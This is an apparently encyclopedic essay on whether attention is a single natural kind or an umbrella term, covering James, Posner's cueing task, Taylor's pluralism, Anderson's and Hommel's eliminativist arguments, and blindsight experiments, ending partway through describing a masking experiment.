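# Whether attention is a single natural kind or an umbrella term

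## What the question asks and what answers there are

Attention is selective. A person who follows one voice at a noisy party, searches a crowd for a friend, or keeps to one train of thought deals with some of what is available and ignores the rest. Psychologists also use the word for staying alert through a dull night shift, doing two things at once, and holding back a wrong response. Philosophers and psychologists have tended to disagree about whether all of this is one thing. Many philosophers expect a single theory to cover every case, while many psychologists think "attention" is an umbrella term for several abilities that have little in common beyond the name.

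### James's remark and what has gathered under the word

"Everyone knows what attention is," wrote the American psychologist William James in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He described attention as the mind taking vivid possession of one of several available objects or trains of thought, and withdrawing from some things to deal properly with others. To explain how this happens, he named two processes that he thought probably occur together whenever anyone attends. One is the adjustment of the sense organs, such as focusing the eyes or sniffing. The other is preparation in imagination, which he illustrated with an example from the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. If someone plays a G on the piano, keeps imagining it and then plays a low C, they can hear the G within the C.

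According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* (2009), James's contemporaries disagreed widely about what attention is. Edward Titchener placed its essence in perception, Alexander Bain in action and G. F. Stout in reflective thought. The English philosopher F. H. Bradley claimed in 1886 that there is "no one kind of act of attention at all". He thought any activity of body or mind would count if interest prompted it and it left the person absorbed in the result. He later changed his mind. In 1896 Karl Groos complained that attempts to say what attention is diverged "in the most disturbing manner" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

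The word has come to cover more since then. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) collected eleven abilities that writers attribute to attention in introductory textbooks and on the internet.

| Name | Ability |
|---|---|
| Focused attention | picking out external events for further processing |
| Selective attention | ignoring misleading information or an irrelevant place |
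| Involuntary attention | processing information that is irrelevant |
| Feature integration | joining up the information that belongs to one event, within one sense or across several |
| Spatial attention | favouring events at a particular place |
| Visual search | looking systematically for a target |
| Divided attention | doing several tasks at once |
| Selective attention for action | controlling where the eyes move |
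| Goal-centred attention | putting one goal ahead of others |
| Object-centred attention | favouring one object, memory or conscious representation over others |
| Sustained attention | storing information for later use, and concentrating while waiting for something that may happen |

Some of these seem to conflict, such as ignoring what is irrelevant and processing it anyway. James included withdrawal from other things in his definition of attention, but divided attention is the ability to attend to several things without withdrawing from any of them. Hommel and colleagues think it highly unlikely that one set of mechanisms is responsible for all eleven.

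Attention may be an umbrella term, but the variety of things the word covers doesn't prove it alone. Burning, rusting and breathing look very different, yet chemists found that all three involve oxidation. *Attention* (Kaldas, 2022) offers a taxonomy of the ways people use the term. This helps a reader identify which sense a writer has in mind, but it leaves open whether the senses refer to one thing or many. Answering that question requires looking at experimental results.

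### The cueing task

The cueing task, an experiment that the American psychologist Michael Posner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, comes up repeatedly in this dispute.

The subject keeps looking at a mark in the middle of a screen. On either side of the mark is a place, often a box, where a target such as an asterisk may appear. A cue comes before the target. In one version, the cue is a flash around one of the boxes, which draws attention by itself; psychologists call this exogenous attention. In the other, the cue is a symbol in the middle, usually an arrow, which the subject has to understand and follow; this is called endogenous attention. The subject presses a button as quickly as possible when the target appears.

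The target appears where the cue pointed on valid trials and on the other side on invalid trials. Experimenters make valid trials more common, for instance 80 valid to 20 invalid, so that subjects benefit from following the cue. Many versions include neutral trials, in which the cue doesn't indicate where the target will appear. Some include trials with no target, which reveal whether a subject presses the button regardless.

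People respond faster on valid trials than on invalid ones, and this difference is the reaction-time advantage. In an invented example, someone takes 300 milliseconds to respond after a neutral cue, 270 after a valid cue and 340 after an invalid one. The valid cue speeds the response by 30 milliseconds and the invalid cue slows it by 40, so the advantage is 70 milliseconds. Psychologists take the advantage as a sign that the subject attended to the cued place. The subject's eyes stay on the central mark, so the advantage cannot come from looking at the right box early, and researchers therefore call this covert attention. They measure only response times, however, so the claim that attention produced the difference is an inference, though a natural one.

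In a later variant, the retro-cue task, the cue comes after the display has gone. The subject sees an array of coloured circles, the array vanishes, and then an arrow points to where one of the circles was. A second array follows, and the subject reports whether a colour has changed. A valid retro-cue improves performance, as a valid cue does in the original task. The two tasks have nearly the same design, but the original cue concerns a place where something is about to appear, while the retro-cue concerns a memory of something that has gone. Whether the subject is doing the same thing in both tasks is a small version of the question whether attention is a single kind.

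### Natural kinds, and a test in three parts

Philosophers phrase the broad version of the question as whether attention is a natural kind. A natural kind is a category whose members share enough properties, for a common reason, that we can expect findings about some of them to hold for the others. Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts categories like "water" and "dog" with "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green, but they have little else in common, so we learn nothing about the tennis balls by studying the apples.

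Paul Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, describes natural kinds as the categories about which scientists can make discoveries, because what they learn from a sample carries over to the whole category. He adds two qualifications that matter for attention. Being a natural kind is a matter of degree, since a category may support anything from slightly better than chance predictions to very reliable ones. It also depends on the subject matter. "Domestic pet" is a useless category for an anatomist, who would have to group goldfish with cats, but it might be a good one for a social psychologist.

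Richard Boyd gave the most widely accepted explanation in the philosophy of biology and psychology of why findings about some members of a kind carry over to others. Henry Taylor (2018) lays it out in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*. On Boyd's view, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism, usually a causal one, produces them together. No member needs every property in the cluster. Wolves typically have four legs, live in packs and howl, but a silent three-legged wolf is still a wolf, because ancestry and interbreeding explain why wolf traits go together. The mechanism also justifies inferring from a few wolves to the rest. Boyd further requires the cluster to be large and its properties to be useful to the science concerned.

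For two things that psychologists call attention, the question is whether they share a mechanism, whether they share a function, and whether findings about one carry over to the other.

All three questions are worth asking because their answers can differ. Griffiths gives the example of wings. A bat's wing and a bird's wing do the same job, and some aerodynamic findings hold for both. But their internal structures are radically different because the two animals evolved wings separately, so a discovery about the bones of one is no guide to the bones of the other. Conversely, threat displays in chimpanzees look very unlike human anger, yet researchers who record which muscles move, and in what order, find the same underlying response, inherited from a common ancestor.

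Griffiths concludes that a shared function is not enough for psychology, which aims to find the mechanisms behind behaviour. That seems right for most of what psychologists and neuroscientists want to know about attention. If a drug, a brain injury or a course of training changes the cueing effect, they want to predict what it does to the retro-cue effect, or to a person's ability to stay alert for an hour. A shared function gives them little basis for such predictions. It may be enough for someone with a different aim, such as an engineer who wants a machine to pick out the relevant part of an image by any method.

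### Four positions

Monism is the view that all cases of attention share one set of properties that makes them attention. Taylor, in *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism*, finds this view almost everywhere in recent philosophy of attention, although its defenders disagree about what the shared properties are. Christopher Mole appeals to what he calls cognitive unison, and Wayne Wu to selection for action. The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an account similar to Wu's. On this account, people attend to a target whenever they mentally select it in order to respond to it, and the cueing task, visual search and the other tasks used to study attention all have this structure. This is a claim about shared function, and the entry leaves open which mechanism does the selecting and even whether attention is a mechanism or something that mechanisms bring about.

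Taylor rejects monism and defends conceptual pluralism, the view that science uses several distinct concepts of attention, none of which is the correct one. He models this view on biology, where some researchers sort organisms into species by ancestry and others by interbreeding or ecological niche, depending on their project. Taylor thinks psychologists do the same when they use "attention" to mean selection in one experiment and readiness in another. A monist can accept that there are several concepts and say that they all fall under a more general one, as "triangle" and "circle" fall under "shape". The two sides disagree about whether any such general concept exists and is useful in psychology.

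Natural kind pluralism is the view that the things called attention are too varied to form one natural kind, whatever the concept of attention is like. It is easy to confuse with conceptual pluralism, and Griffiths suspects that many of his critics made the corresponding mistake about emotion. He separates the two issues with the category "object beyond the moon's orbit". The concept has one meaning and a clear condition for membership, and many objects meet that condition, including Mars, the Pole Star and the Andromeda galaxy. But, as *Don't give up on basic emotions* points out, the category's members share hardly anything besides their location, so a discovery about Mars is no guide to the Pole Star.

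Monism and natural kind pluralism could both be true. If one definition of attention fit every case, monism would be true, but attention might still be like the objects beyond the moon's orbit, which share a definition even though no body of findings holds across them. Taylor makes this point himself, so he sets natural kind pluralism aside and argues against monism at the level of concepts.

Eliminativism is the view that science should stop using the term or concept "attention". Hommel and colleagues hold this view, arguing that the word covers too much and that psychologists use it both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. They would drop "attention" as the name of a particular system in the mind or brain and study the various processes of selection directly.

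The claim that attention does not exist is stronger than the claim that it is not a natural kind. Astronomers stopped sorting objects by whether they lie beyond the moon without concluding that Mars was unreal, whereas chemists who gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, concluded that it did not exist. Sceptics about attention often sound like the chemists. The psychologist Alan Allport wrote in 1993 that "qua causal mechanism, there can be no such thing as attention", which rules out a cause of that name but not that people attend to things. Taylor counts Britt Anderson's 2011 paper "There is no such thing as attention" among the denials that attention exists. Anderson's own later summary, in the Britt Lab's *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021), rests on the narrower point that psychology has failed to use the word productively, which he treats as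 one example of a general fragmentation of concepts.

None of the other positions settles whether to keep the word "attention". Vitamins are a chemically mixed group, and Griffiths denies that "vitamin" is a natural kind, yet the word does no harm on food labels. In his doctoral thesis, Taylor combined pluralism with a proposal to drop "attention" in certain contexts in psychology and philosophy, and presumably to keep it in others. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) replies to the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz's worry that research on visual attention is in crisis. It defends "attention" as a relatively loose concept that has served the field well, and warns that a single definition can mislead researchers.

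### When there may be no yes or no

In his 2018 paper, Taylor argues that it may be indeterminate whether emotions form a natural kind, and likewise for concepts (the mental representations people use to classify things). Arguments about natural kinds usually assume that a category either is one or isn't.

He starts from an unresolved disagreement between Daniel Weiskopf and Edouard Machery over whether concepts form a natural kind. Weiskopf thinks they do, partly because people store all of them in long-term memory. Machery answers that the rules for storing and retrieving them probably differ from one type of concept to another. Each is right at his own level of detail. Boyd's account doesn't settle the disagreement, because it leaves open how many shared properties are enough, how finely to describe them, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

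Taylor asks how scientists use the shared properties in actual research. On one view, all emotions involve an appraisal of the situation, which leads scientists to expect emotional reactions in sheep and cattle as well as in people. But their experiments test narrower predictions, such as that a sudden event will startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, or that a novel one will make it turn and look. The general property motivates the research, but most of the tested predictions come from more specific properties. Taylor thinks this is too much success to deny that emotion is a natural kind and too little to say that it is one. He means that there is currently no fact of the matter, not just that nobody has discovered it. If so, psychologists can't use emotion's status as a natural kind to argue for keeping or dropping the word, and they might do better to ask practical questions, such as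 how many merely verbal disputes the word causes.

He does not argue this for attention, but the same might be true of it. The idea of "selecting something in order to respond to it" might mainly give psychologists a reason to run experiments, while the predictions they test come from narrower ideas about cued places or conflicting responses.

Taylor's argument depends on the premise that a category is a natural kind partly because of its role in successful prediction and explanation, so its status can change as the science does. One can reject this premise. Someone who thinks gold was a natural kind long before chemistry existed will answer that Taylor has described the present limits of psychology, and that "indeterminate" here only means "not yet known".

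## The case for dropping the word "attention"

Eliminativists argue from how psychologists already use the word "attention", so they do not have to settle whether attention is a natural kind. In their view, this usage presents mere descriptions as explanations and leads researchers to pursue questions that have no answer.

Doubts like these are almost as old as experimental psychology. F. H. Bradley raised them in the title of his 1886 essay, "Is There Any Special Activity of Attention?" On Hommel and colleagues' reading, he complained that people applied the word to many phenomena and cared little about the processes behind them. James wrote that attention "may have to go, like many a faculty once deemed essential", but he was setting out the view that attention is only an effect of other mental processes in order to attack it. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent revived the topic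 in 1958 with *Perception and Communication*, but left the word out of the title of his 1982 review of the field, "Task combination and selective intake of information". Broadbent (1984) described the emphasis of the 1958 book in the same two phrases, and agreed that its framework needed to give way to another. Allport denied in a 1993 review that attention could be a causal mechanism, and asked in its title whether psychologists had "been asking the wrong questions". Vincent Di Lollo called attention "a sterile concept" in the title of a 2018 paper, and proposed replacing it with iterative reentry, the repeated passing of signals back and forth between higher and lower levels of the visual system.

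Britt Anderson's *There is no such thing as attention* (2011) opens by complaining that research on attention has made little progress. Aristotle asked whether a person can perceive two objects at the same instant, and psychologists were still calling a version of that question fundamental in 2007. Lucretius held that people see sharply only what their minds have prepared for, and this is still a research topic. Anderson points out that Lucretius also wrote about atoms, which science now understands far better. The comparison proves less than he wants, because a question can stay the same while the answers improve, as when physicists still ask what matter is made of. His case depends on the more specific faults that he and the other critics find in the word.

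### Too many meanings

The usual evidence against the word is the list of eleven abilities that Hommel and colleagues collected, and Anderson adds some stranger examples. Psychologists speak of an attention deficit, as if attention were a quantity that someone could run short of. They also speak of a "disengage deficit", as if it were a pointer stuck in one direction, and of an attention span, as if it had a length. He thinks researchers feel free to add their own definitions because there are already so many. He quotes two neuroscientists who described certain neurons as selecting targets for "possible but easily cancelable saccades" (rapid eye movements) and offered this as a good definition of visual attention, though he knows of nobody else who defines it that way.

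Hommel and Colzato (2015), in *Learning from history*, trace the difficulty of defining attention to everyday speech. People say that they couldn't attend a class, that something has come to their attention, and that soldiers stand to attention. Nobody expects one definition to cover all of these, so there was never much reason to expect one for the senses that psychologists borrowed from everyday speech. Researchers on different kinds of attention now use different terms, go to different symposia and publish in different journals, so sharing the word does little to bring them together.

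Ambiguity alone is a weak reason for dropping a word, since an author can add an adjective or a definition. Kaldas calls attention "definitionally promiscuous" but still finds it worth sorting its senses into a taxonomy. The case for dropping the word is stronger when the ambiguity hides a failure to explain anything. Hainline, in *Summary commentary*, cites a warning by the textbook writers Michael Eysenck and Mark Keane that a concept used to explain everything might explain nothing.

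### One word for the problem and the solution

Suppose a psychologist says that people in the cueing task respond faster after a valid cue because they were attending to the cued place. When asked for evidence of this, the psychologist points to the faster response. This explanation is circular because it uses "attention" to name both the faster response and what explains it.

Hommel and colleagues find the same double meaning in theories of attention. Some psychologists use "attention" to mean a bottleneck, a limit on how much the mind can process at once, while others use it to mean how the mind copes with that limit. A reader can't tell from the word alone which one an author means.

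Anderson proposes testing the word "attention" by deleting it and seeing whether any explanation is lost. He tries this on a passage by Anne Treisman, a psychologist who studied visual search. She wrote that people make some visual discriminations automatically, "without attention" and across the whole visual field at once, while others "require focused attention" and go one step at a time. Without the two references to attention, the passage still describes some discriminations as running in parallel and others in series.

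Anderson also applies the test to his own work. In 2008 he and David Sheinberg recorded neurons in the anterior inferior temporal cortex, part of the visual system, and found that the neurons fired more when a target appeared at its more likely time. He reported this as an effect of "temporal attention". But the experimenters had manipulated only the delay between cue and target, and how well the cue predicted the delay. He now thinks he should have reported an effect of prior probability, meaning how likely an event is before it happens. Unlike "attention", that description leads to a further prediction, that the change in firing should be proportional to the change in how well the cue predicts the delay.

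This is the best example in the eliminativist literature, because it shows how the word harmed an actual experiment. The Treisman example is less fair. In her feature integration theory, attention has a definite job: it joins features such as colour and shape when both belong to one object, and it does so one place at a time. Anderson himself draws the prediction that people who get a target's position wrong should still be able to identify it if it differs from the rest in a single feature, but not if it is a particular combination of features. The word contributes to this prediction, so it has a use in the theory even if the prediction fails. Deleting it from one sentence of a summary doesn't show that the theory can do without it.

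A well-known way to avoid circularity is to measure the supposed cause separately from its effect. For example, an experimenter can infer from a faster response that a subject attended to the left, then use this to predict what the subject will remember. The prediction can turn out wrong, so the explanation is not circular. Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" were also placeholders, since nobody knew what they were, but they predicted the proportions of tall and short pea plants in later generations.

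### An effect taken for a cause

Anderson's central claim is that psychologists have reified attention, treating an abstract label as a thing that acts. Neuroscientists write that attention increases the sensitivity of neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. In his view, the experimenters gave something such as an instruction, a cue or a reward, the neurons became more sensitive, and "attention" is a name for that result. He compares the mistake to concluding that pneumonia makes bacteria divide because patients with pneumonia always have more bacteria than patients without it.

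Anderson takes his positive proposal from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who wrote in 1949 that an experimenter who refers to attention means that something besides the immediately preceding stimulation of the sense organs is controlling the response. Used this way, the word marks a result that has not been explained. At the 2024 symposium *Attention: accept, reject, or major revisions?*, Anderson said that the label shows there is something to explain, not that anyone has explained it. The neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis, whose midbrain experiments bear on the same point, also treats attention as an effect of selection processes. *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning* (2018) presents his view as a reversal of the traditional one, in which attention does the selecting.

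Some defenders of the word accept much of this. Wayne Wu, speaking at the same symposium, said that attention is real and that psychologists can explain it, but that it is not a neural mechanism and so does not explain anything in that sense. He and Anderson therefore disagree much less than their slogans suggest. Both want psychologists to explain why a cue speeds a response, and both deny that a separate thing called attention comes between the two and causes the speedup.

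But a label for an effect can still be part of a causal explanation. Practice consists of different processes in a pianist and a surgeon, and it would be odd to look for the brain's practice centre, yet practice explains why both improve. Mole and Henry use this example in *What is Attention?*, along with haste. A hasty person may be adding up figures or sewing on a button, so knowing that she is hasty doesn't reveal which processes are under way, but it does help explain her mistakes. They think attention works the same way. "She got it right because she was paying attention" can then be true and informative even though no mechanism of attention exists. Anderson therefore moves too quickly from "attention is not a mechanism" to "attention never causes anything". This point doesn't help the neuroscientists he quotes, who were writing about neurons and did need a mechanism.

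### Boundaries that the data do not respect

Another complaint concerns the distinctions that come with the word. Anderson thinks psychologists like to divide phenomena into two kinds and then spend years testing whether the division is real. He compares asking whether a cue is endogenous or exogenous to asking whether an object is pink or purple, when some objects are both and many are neither. A picture of eyes looking sideways directs people as an arrow does, though it is not a learned symbol. A sudden flash may have little or no effect on someone who is concentrating elsewhere.

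Anderson also argues that processing before attention differs from processing with it only in degree, whereas Treisman's theory requires a difference in kind. In one of the experiments behind the theory, subjects identified both single-feature targets and combinations correctly about 80 per cent of the time. When they placed the target one position away from where it was, they still identified 82 per cent of the single-feature targets and 72 per cent of the combinations. When they were two or more positions out, they identified 68 and 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is less damaging than he implies, since guessing between two possible targets would give the same result. But the decline from 82 to 68 per cent for single features is awkward for the theory, which predicts that identifying those targets does not depend on locating them.

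Hommel and colleagues' first test case is a long-standing dispute about the boundary between attention and intention. It concerns the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain that most researchers regard as the core of selective attention. Neurons there reflect where an animal is attending, and damage often leads to spatial neglect, in which patients disregard one side of space. Other research ties the same region to movement. It has strong two-way connections with frontal areas that plan movements, and its neurons respond differently to an identical stimulus depending on what the animal does in response. Inactivating the region biases animals' free choices but does not affect their decisions about visual evidence.

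Researchers tried to settle the matter by defining attention as whatever limits the flow of sensory information into thought, and intention as the will to perform an action. A well-designed experiment should be able to separate two things so different, but by 2019, in the debate's fifth decade, none had done so cleanly. A 2001 review by Jody Culham and Nancy Kanwisher had already suggested that neither side's hypothesis might match the way the parietal lobes are organised.

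Meanwhile, experimenters found action and perception affecting each other at every turn:

- People discriminate details better at the place where their eyes are about to land, just before the eyes move.
- They also discriminate better at the place they are about to reach for, even while their eyes stay still.
- Preparing to grasp something makes it easier to spot an object of unusual size, and preparing to point makes it easier to spot one in an unusual position.
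- A hand on its way to a target veers towards or away from other objects nearby, so the choice among objects was still going on when the movement began.

Hommel and colleagues conclude that selection is not completed in an attention system before the result passes to an intention system. The hand movements are good evidence for that. They are weaker evidence that the distinction between attention and intention is useless, because two things can constantly influence each other and still be distinct, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Two functions can also be distinct even if the same brain region performs both.

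Still, this example favors the eliminativists. When an experimenter keeps the stimulus the same and changes the action, the relevant contrast is between what the animal sees and what it does, and both can be described without "attention" or "intention". For forty years, researchers asked whether the parietal cortex is for attention or for intention, a question the recordings could not answer. On Hommel and colleagues' account, the region helps the animal select and control its interactions with objects. Experimenters label its activity "attention", "intention" or "decision-making" depending on which part of the task they have varied.

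### Adding a third factor

Their second test case is an attempt to repair the standard explanation of selection. Psychologists had long attributed selection to two factors, the subject's goals and the salience of the stimulus, meaning how much it stands out. By 2012 Edward Awh, Artem Belopolsky and Jan Theeuwes had concluded that this division left too much out. People keep favouring things they have selected before, or that have brought them rewards, even when those things neither stand out nor serve a current goal. The three researchers therefore added selection history to the list. All three factors feed into a priority map, a representation in which each place has a score, and the place with the highest score is selected.

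Hommel and colleagues accept that history matters but object to how the model uses it, partly because its three factors (goals, salience and history) overlap. People who are about to grasp an object become more sensitive to its size and orientation. They presumably learned this over years of grasping things, so history has already shaped the effect of their goals. History may shape salience too, since the features that stand out for children change over the first years of life.

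The new factor also divides into parts. People have selected some things without getting a reward, so selection history and reward history differ. Reward divides further, because people prefer a rewarding target more strongly when its advantage is a better chance of reward than when it is a smaller penalty for failure. In one set of rapid reaching tasks, people's hands veered toward targets that brought gains about 100 milliseconds earlier than they veered away from targets that brought losses. In slower choices, people usually show the opposite bias and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

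The critics object most to the map that is supposed to combine many influences into one choice. They argue that a theory needs to explain how the brain combines these influences, and a map whose only function is to combine them locates the problem without solving it. They compare this to the resource theories of the 1970s, which began with a single pool of mental effort. Theorists added more pools to fit awkward findings, until the theory made no systematic predictions.

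The objection about overlap seems the weakest of these. Height depends on both genes and diet, and the two interact, but we still distinguish them. The distinction is useful if experimenters can vary one factor while holding the others steady, and with reward they often can. The objection about the map is stronger, and it applies equally to milder revisions. At the 2024 symposium, Sarah Shomstein proposed that many factors feed the priority map, each with a weight that changes with the situation. Unless something independent fixes the weights, a theorist can choose them afterwards to fit any result. If experimenters can measure the weights in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another, the model explains something, whether or not it includes the word "attention".

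### Starting from known mechanisms

Hommel and colleagues want psychologists to switch from the usual "analytic" method to a "synthetic" one. The analytic method starts from a phenomenon with a familiar name, defines it, divides it into parts and looks for a mechanism behind each part. The synthetic method starts from a mechanism that researchers understand and asks how much behaviour it can explain, whatever that behaviour is called. Their main example is the tectum, in the midbrain. Its human counterpart, the superior colliculus, helps control where the eyes, head and hands move.

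In early relatives of the vertebrates, a single patch of light-sensitive tissue drove an escape response. In a later lineage the patch split in two, one on each side of the head. Each eye sent signals to the tectum on the opposite side, and each half of the tectum drove movement on its own side of the body, so a shadow on the left made the animal turn right. As the eyes developed lenses and began to form images, the tectum became a map of escape movements, with a direction of flight for each place a threat might come from.

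Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 550 million years ago, have this map. They also have a second map, towards the front of the tectum, that covers the space ahead of them. Its connections mostly cross to the other side of the body, so the animal turns towards a stimulus in that space.

The two circuits need to handle simultaneous stimuli differently. If shadows loom 45 degrees to a fish's left and 45 degrees to its right, one sends it towards the back right and the other towards the back left. Averaging the two movements sends the fish straight back, away from both shadows. If food appears in the same two places, averaging a left turn and an equal right turn sends the fish straight ahead, between the two pieces, and it gets neither. An approach circuit therefore has to select one movement. It can do this through lateral inhibition, in which the neurons for each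 movement suppress the neurons for its rivals. A small advantage grows until one movement remains, an outcome that researchers call winner-take-all.

The fish has withdrawn from one thing to deal effectively with another, which is James's description of attention almost word for word, yet no part of the fish has the job of attending. Hommel and colleagues extend the story to primates. As the cerebral cortex expanded, it came to contain parallel circuits for reaching, grasping, looking and other actions, each with its own way of representing space and its own competition between targets. Primates see fine detail only at the centre of gaze, so most other actions depend on where the eyes point, and the system for directing gaze came to look like a general controller of attention.

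This account explains selection without circularity. It derives the need for selection from the fact that an animal can't swim in two directions at once, and it implies that selection is unnecessary where a compromise between movements works, as in escape. Its evolutionary part is less secure. Hommel and colleagues admit that it is often very hard to know why a change occurred, even when the order of changes is fairly clear. The account is also far from explaining the laboratory tasks, because competition between movements would have to explain why the cueing advantage appears while the eyes stay still. Hommel and colleagues answer that the superior colliculus also helps to control covert attention.

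If every action circuit runs its own competition, as this account holds, findings about how winner-take-all competition works should carry over from one circuit to another, though findings about how each circuit represents space may not. But the findings about competition would also apply beyond attention. Hommel and Colzato think the same principle probably contributes to retrieving memories and regulating emotions as well as to selecting targets. They report that it led them to predict and find differences between groups of people in attention, creative thinking and even religious belief, though such comparisons are only indirect evidence about neurons. A process shared this widely supports predictions but gives us no reason to group its effects as "attention".

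### Describing tasks by their probabilities

Anderson's replacement describes the experimental situation instead of the animal's evolutionary past. A Bayesian decision process takes three inputs: how probable each state of the world was beforehand, how likely the present evidence would be in each state, and what the person gains or loses by each action in each state. From these it calculates which action has the greatest expected gain. For two possible states the central step is:

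odds after the evidence = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In an invented cueing trial, 80 per cent of targets appear on the cued left side, so the odds initially favour the left by 4 to 1. The subject then sees a faint blur that would be twice as likely if the target were on the right, which reduces the odds to 4 × 1 to 1 × 2, or 2 to 1 for the left. If the experimenter gives one point for a correct left response and three for a correct right response, choosing left earns two-thirds of a point on average and choosing right earns one, so the subject should choose right. The calculation replaces what a psychologist might call attention to the cue, the stimulus and the reward with numbers that the experimenter controls.

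Anderson cites results that fit his argument. In a 1977 experiment, four people learned where letters were likely to appear, and a model that divided search effort optimally according to those probabilities predicted how three of them searched. In another study, when people looked at pictures missing an expected object, their first eye movements still went to its probable location. When experimenters varied both the probability of a target and the reward for finding it, the two together predicted response times better than either alone.

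He acknowledges that a theorist could decide after the fact that whatever people looked at must have been valuable to them, which would be the same circular reasoning under a new name. He suggests defining each quantity independently. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi did this for surprise by measuring how far an observation shifts an ideal observer's beliefs, and found that people tend to look where this measure is high. He says less about another limit of the vocabulary. It specifies the best choice given the evidence, but experiments on doing two things at once are mostly about why people fall short of that choice.

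### From variety to elimination

Both replacements are useful, but that does not mean the word has to be dropped. Eliminativists often argue that "attention" is a defective concept because no single process occurs whenever people attend. Mole and Henry reply that this does not follow, since no single process occurs whenever people hurry, and "haste" is not a defective concept. They seem to be right about the inference, but they agree with the eliminativists about the brain. On their view, nobody should look for a network that implements attention, or expect attentive colour discrimination to take as long as attentive search. The word would keep its meaning, but neuroscientists would have much less to discover about attention.

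Using a concept circularly discredits the explanation, but it is less clear that it discredits the concept. A student who says that people recall things because they have a memory has explained nothing, though "memory" is still a sensible name for what psychologists are trying to explain. Hommel and colleagues anticipate this comparison and think similar arguments apply to memory and emotion, and perhaps to cognition itself. Some readers will find this consistent, but others will suspect that an argument that threatens most psychological terms relies on a standard no such term could meet.

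The eliminativist could answer that "attention" is worse than other words because even careful researchers keep using it in circular explanations. The examples give this some support, but they also suggest that changing the word would not be enough. *Illusory Essences*, a paper on bias in psychological theorising, treats "attention" as one instance of a widespread tendency to assume that a label names one underlying thing. Anderson finds the same circularity in the theory of biased competition, on which objects compete for processing in the brain and the relevant ones have an advantage. If the only evidence that an object is relevant is that it wins, "bias" explains no more than "attention" did.

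The most obvious substitute, "selection", has the same weakness. Hommel and colleagues want psychologists to study "selection processes", but Allport had already asked in 1993 what "selection" meant. Taylor points out that eye movements and early visual processing both select information, so the word alone distinguishes very little. Taylor also thinks the separate concepts of attention are each useful in experiments. If so, there is much less reason to replace them.

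A replacement vocabulary would also have to cover the abilities now grouped under "attention". Hommel and colleagues base their objection on eleven abilities, but they say they will concentrate on visual selective attention, and their alternative deals with choosing between targets and actions. Their example of a fish with two pieces of food ahead of it does not help explain why a radar operator misses more signals after an hour on watch. Anderson can treat part of readiness as expectation about when a signal will come, but expectation is not the same as staying awake. Other mechanisms may explain these other abilities, as the synthetic method would suggest. Hommel and colleagues write that they are "not advocating an alternative theory at this point" but suggesting a different theoretical perspective.

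Neither Anderson nor Hommel and colleagues deny that people select, concentrate and fail to notice things. Anderson wants to keep "attentional" as an adjective for a class of results, but objects to the noun. Hommel and colleagues reject "attention" as the name of a system. They also hope, more radically, that if the synthetic method succeeds, nobody will need the concept even to describe what there is to explain. According to the Britt Lab's summary of his 2021 paper, Anderson blames the trouble on psychology's lack of theory and suggests that category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the relations between them, might provide a helpful language.

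Psychologists have also given up large parts of the traditional account of attention while keeping the word. *A selective review of selective attention research from the past century* (2001) recommends treating selective attention as a broad topic rather than a single explanatory process, which is close to what Anderson asks for. *Imagine No Resources* (2026) questions the assumption, relied on by theorists since Broadbent, that attention has a limited capacity, but its subtitle still begins "Attention is". Ruth Rosenholtz instead banned the word from her laboratory for a year.

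## What researchers mean by attention in different experiments

Taylor bases his conceptual pluralism on the same variety of uses that eliminativists see as a problem. His 2018 paper *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism* draws evidence from research into self-control, readiness and vision without awareness. He argues that researchers in each area have good reasons for their own concept of attention, and that psychology would gain nothing from one definition covering all three.

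### Discs that GY did not see

Much of the research on attention without awareness began with a man researchers call GY. When he was eight, a car accident damaged the left side of his striate cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. He has blindsight: he denies seeing anything in one part of his visual field, his "blind field", but can often guess correctly whether something has appeared there. According to Taylor (2015), in *Consciousness and the Heterogeneity of Attention*, GY mentioned during an unrelated experiment that he had been trying to pay attention to things in his blind field, and the researchers decided to test whether he could.

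In *Attention without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999) adapted the cueing task for GY, a man with blindsight. An arrow in the healthy part of his visual field pointed to a place in the blind part. A small disc then appeared there, elsewhere in the blind field, or not at all. When a tone sounded, GY pressed a button if he felt that a disc had appeared. His guesses were better than chance, and he responded faster when the arrow had pointed to the disc, but he never reported seeing one. In another version the cue was a pair of bars in the blind field, so he saw neither the cue nor the target. He still responded faster when the cue correctly indicated the target's location.

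Mole suggested that GY might have attended only to a region of space, which he was conscious of, and not to the disc, but a later experiment made this less likely. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) had GY judge whether a bar in his blind field was horizontal or vertical. He was faster when a cue had indicated the bar's position, and no less accurate. Taylor finds this convincing, because GY had to process the bar itself to judge its orientation. A defender of Mole's suggestion could still say that attending to a place helps people process whatever is there. But researchers later found that a cue speeds responses to a target more when the target is inside the same invisible rectangle as the cue than when it is equally far away but outside the rectangle. This is hard to explain by attention to space alone,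 and Mole changed his mind.

GY's brain may have reorganised itself after the accident, so in 2008 Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood ran a similar experiment on four people with normal vision (*Attended but unseen*). An arrow in the middle of the screen pointed up or down. A red disc and a green disc then flashed for 20 milliseconds, one above the middle and one below. After a gap of 40 milliseconds, two rings appeared where the discs had been, each just large enough to fit around a disc. At this timing people see the rings but not the discs, an effect called metacontrast masking. The two rings always matched each other in colour, and the subjects pressed a button to report that colour.

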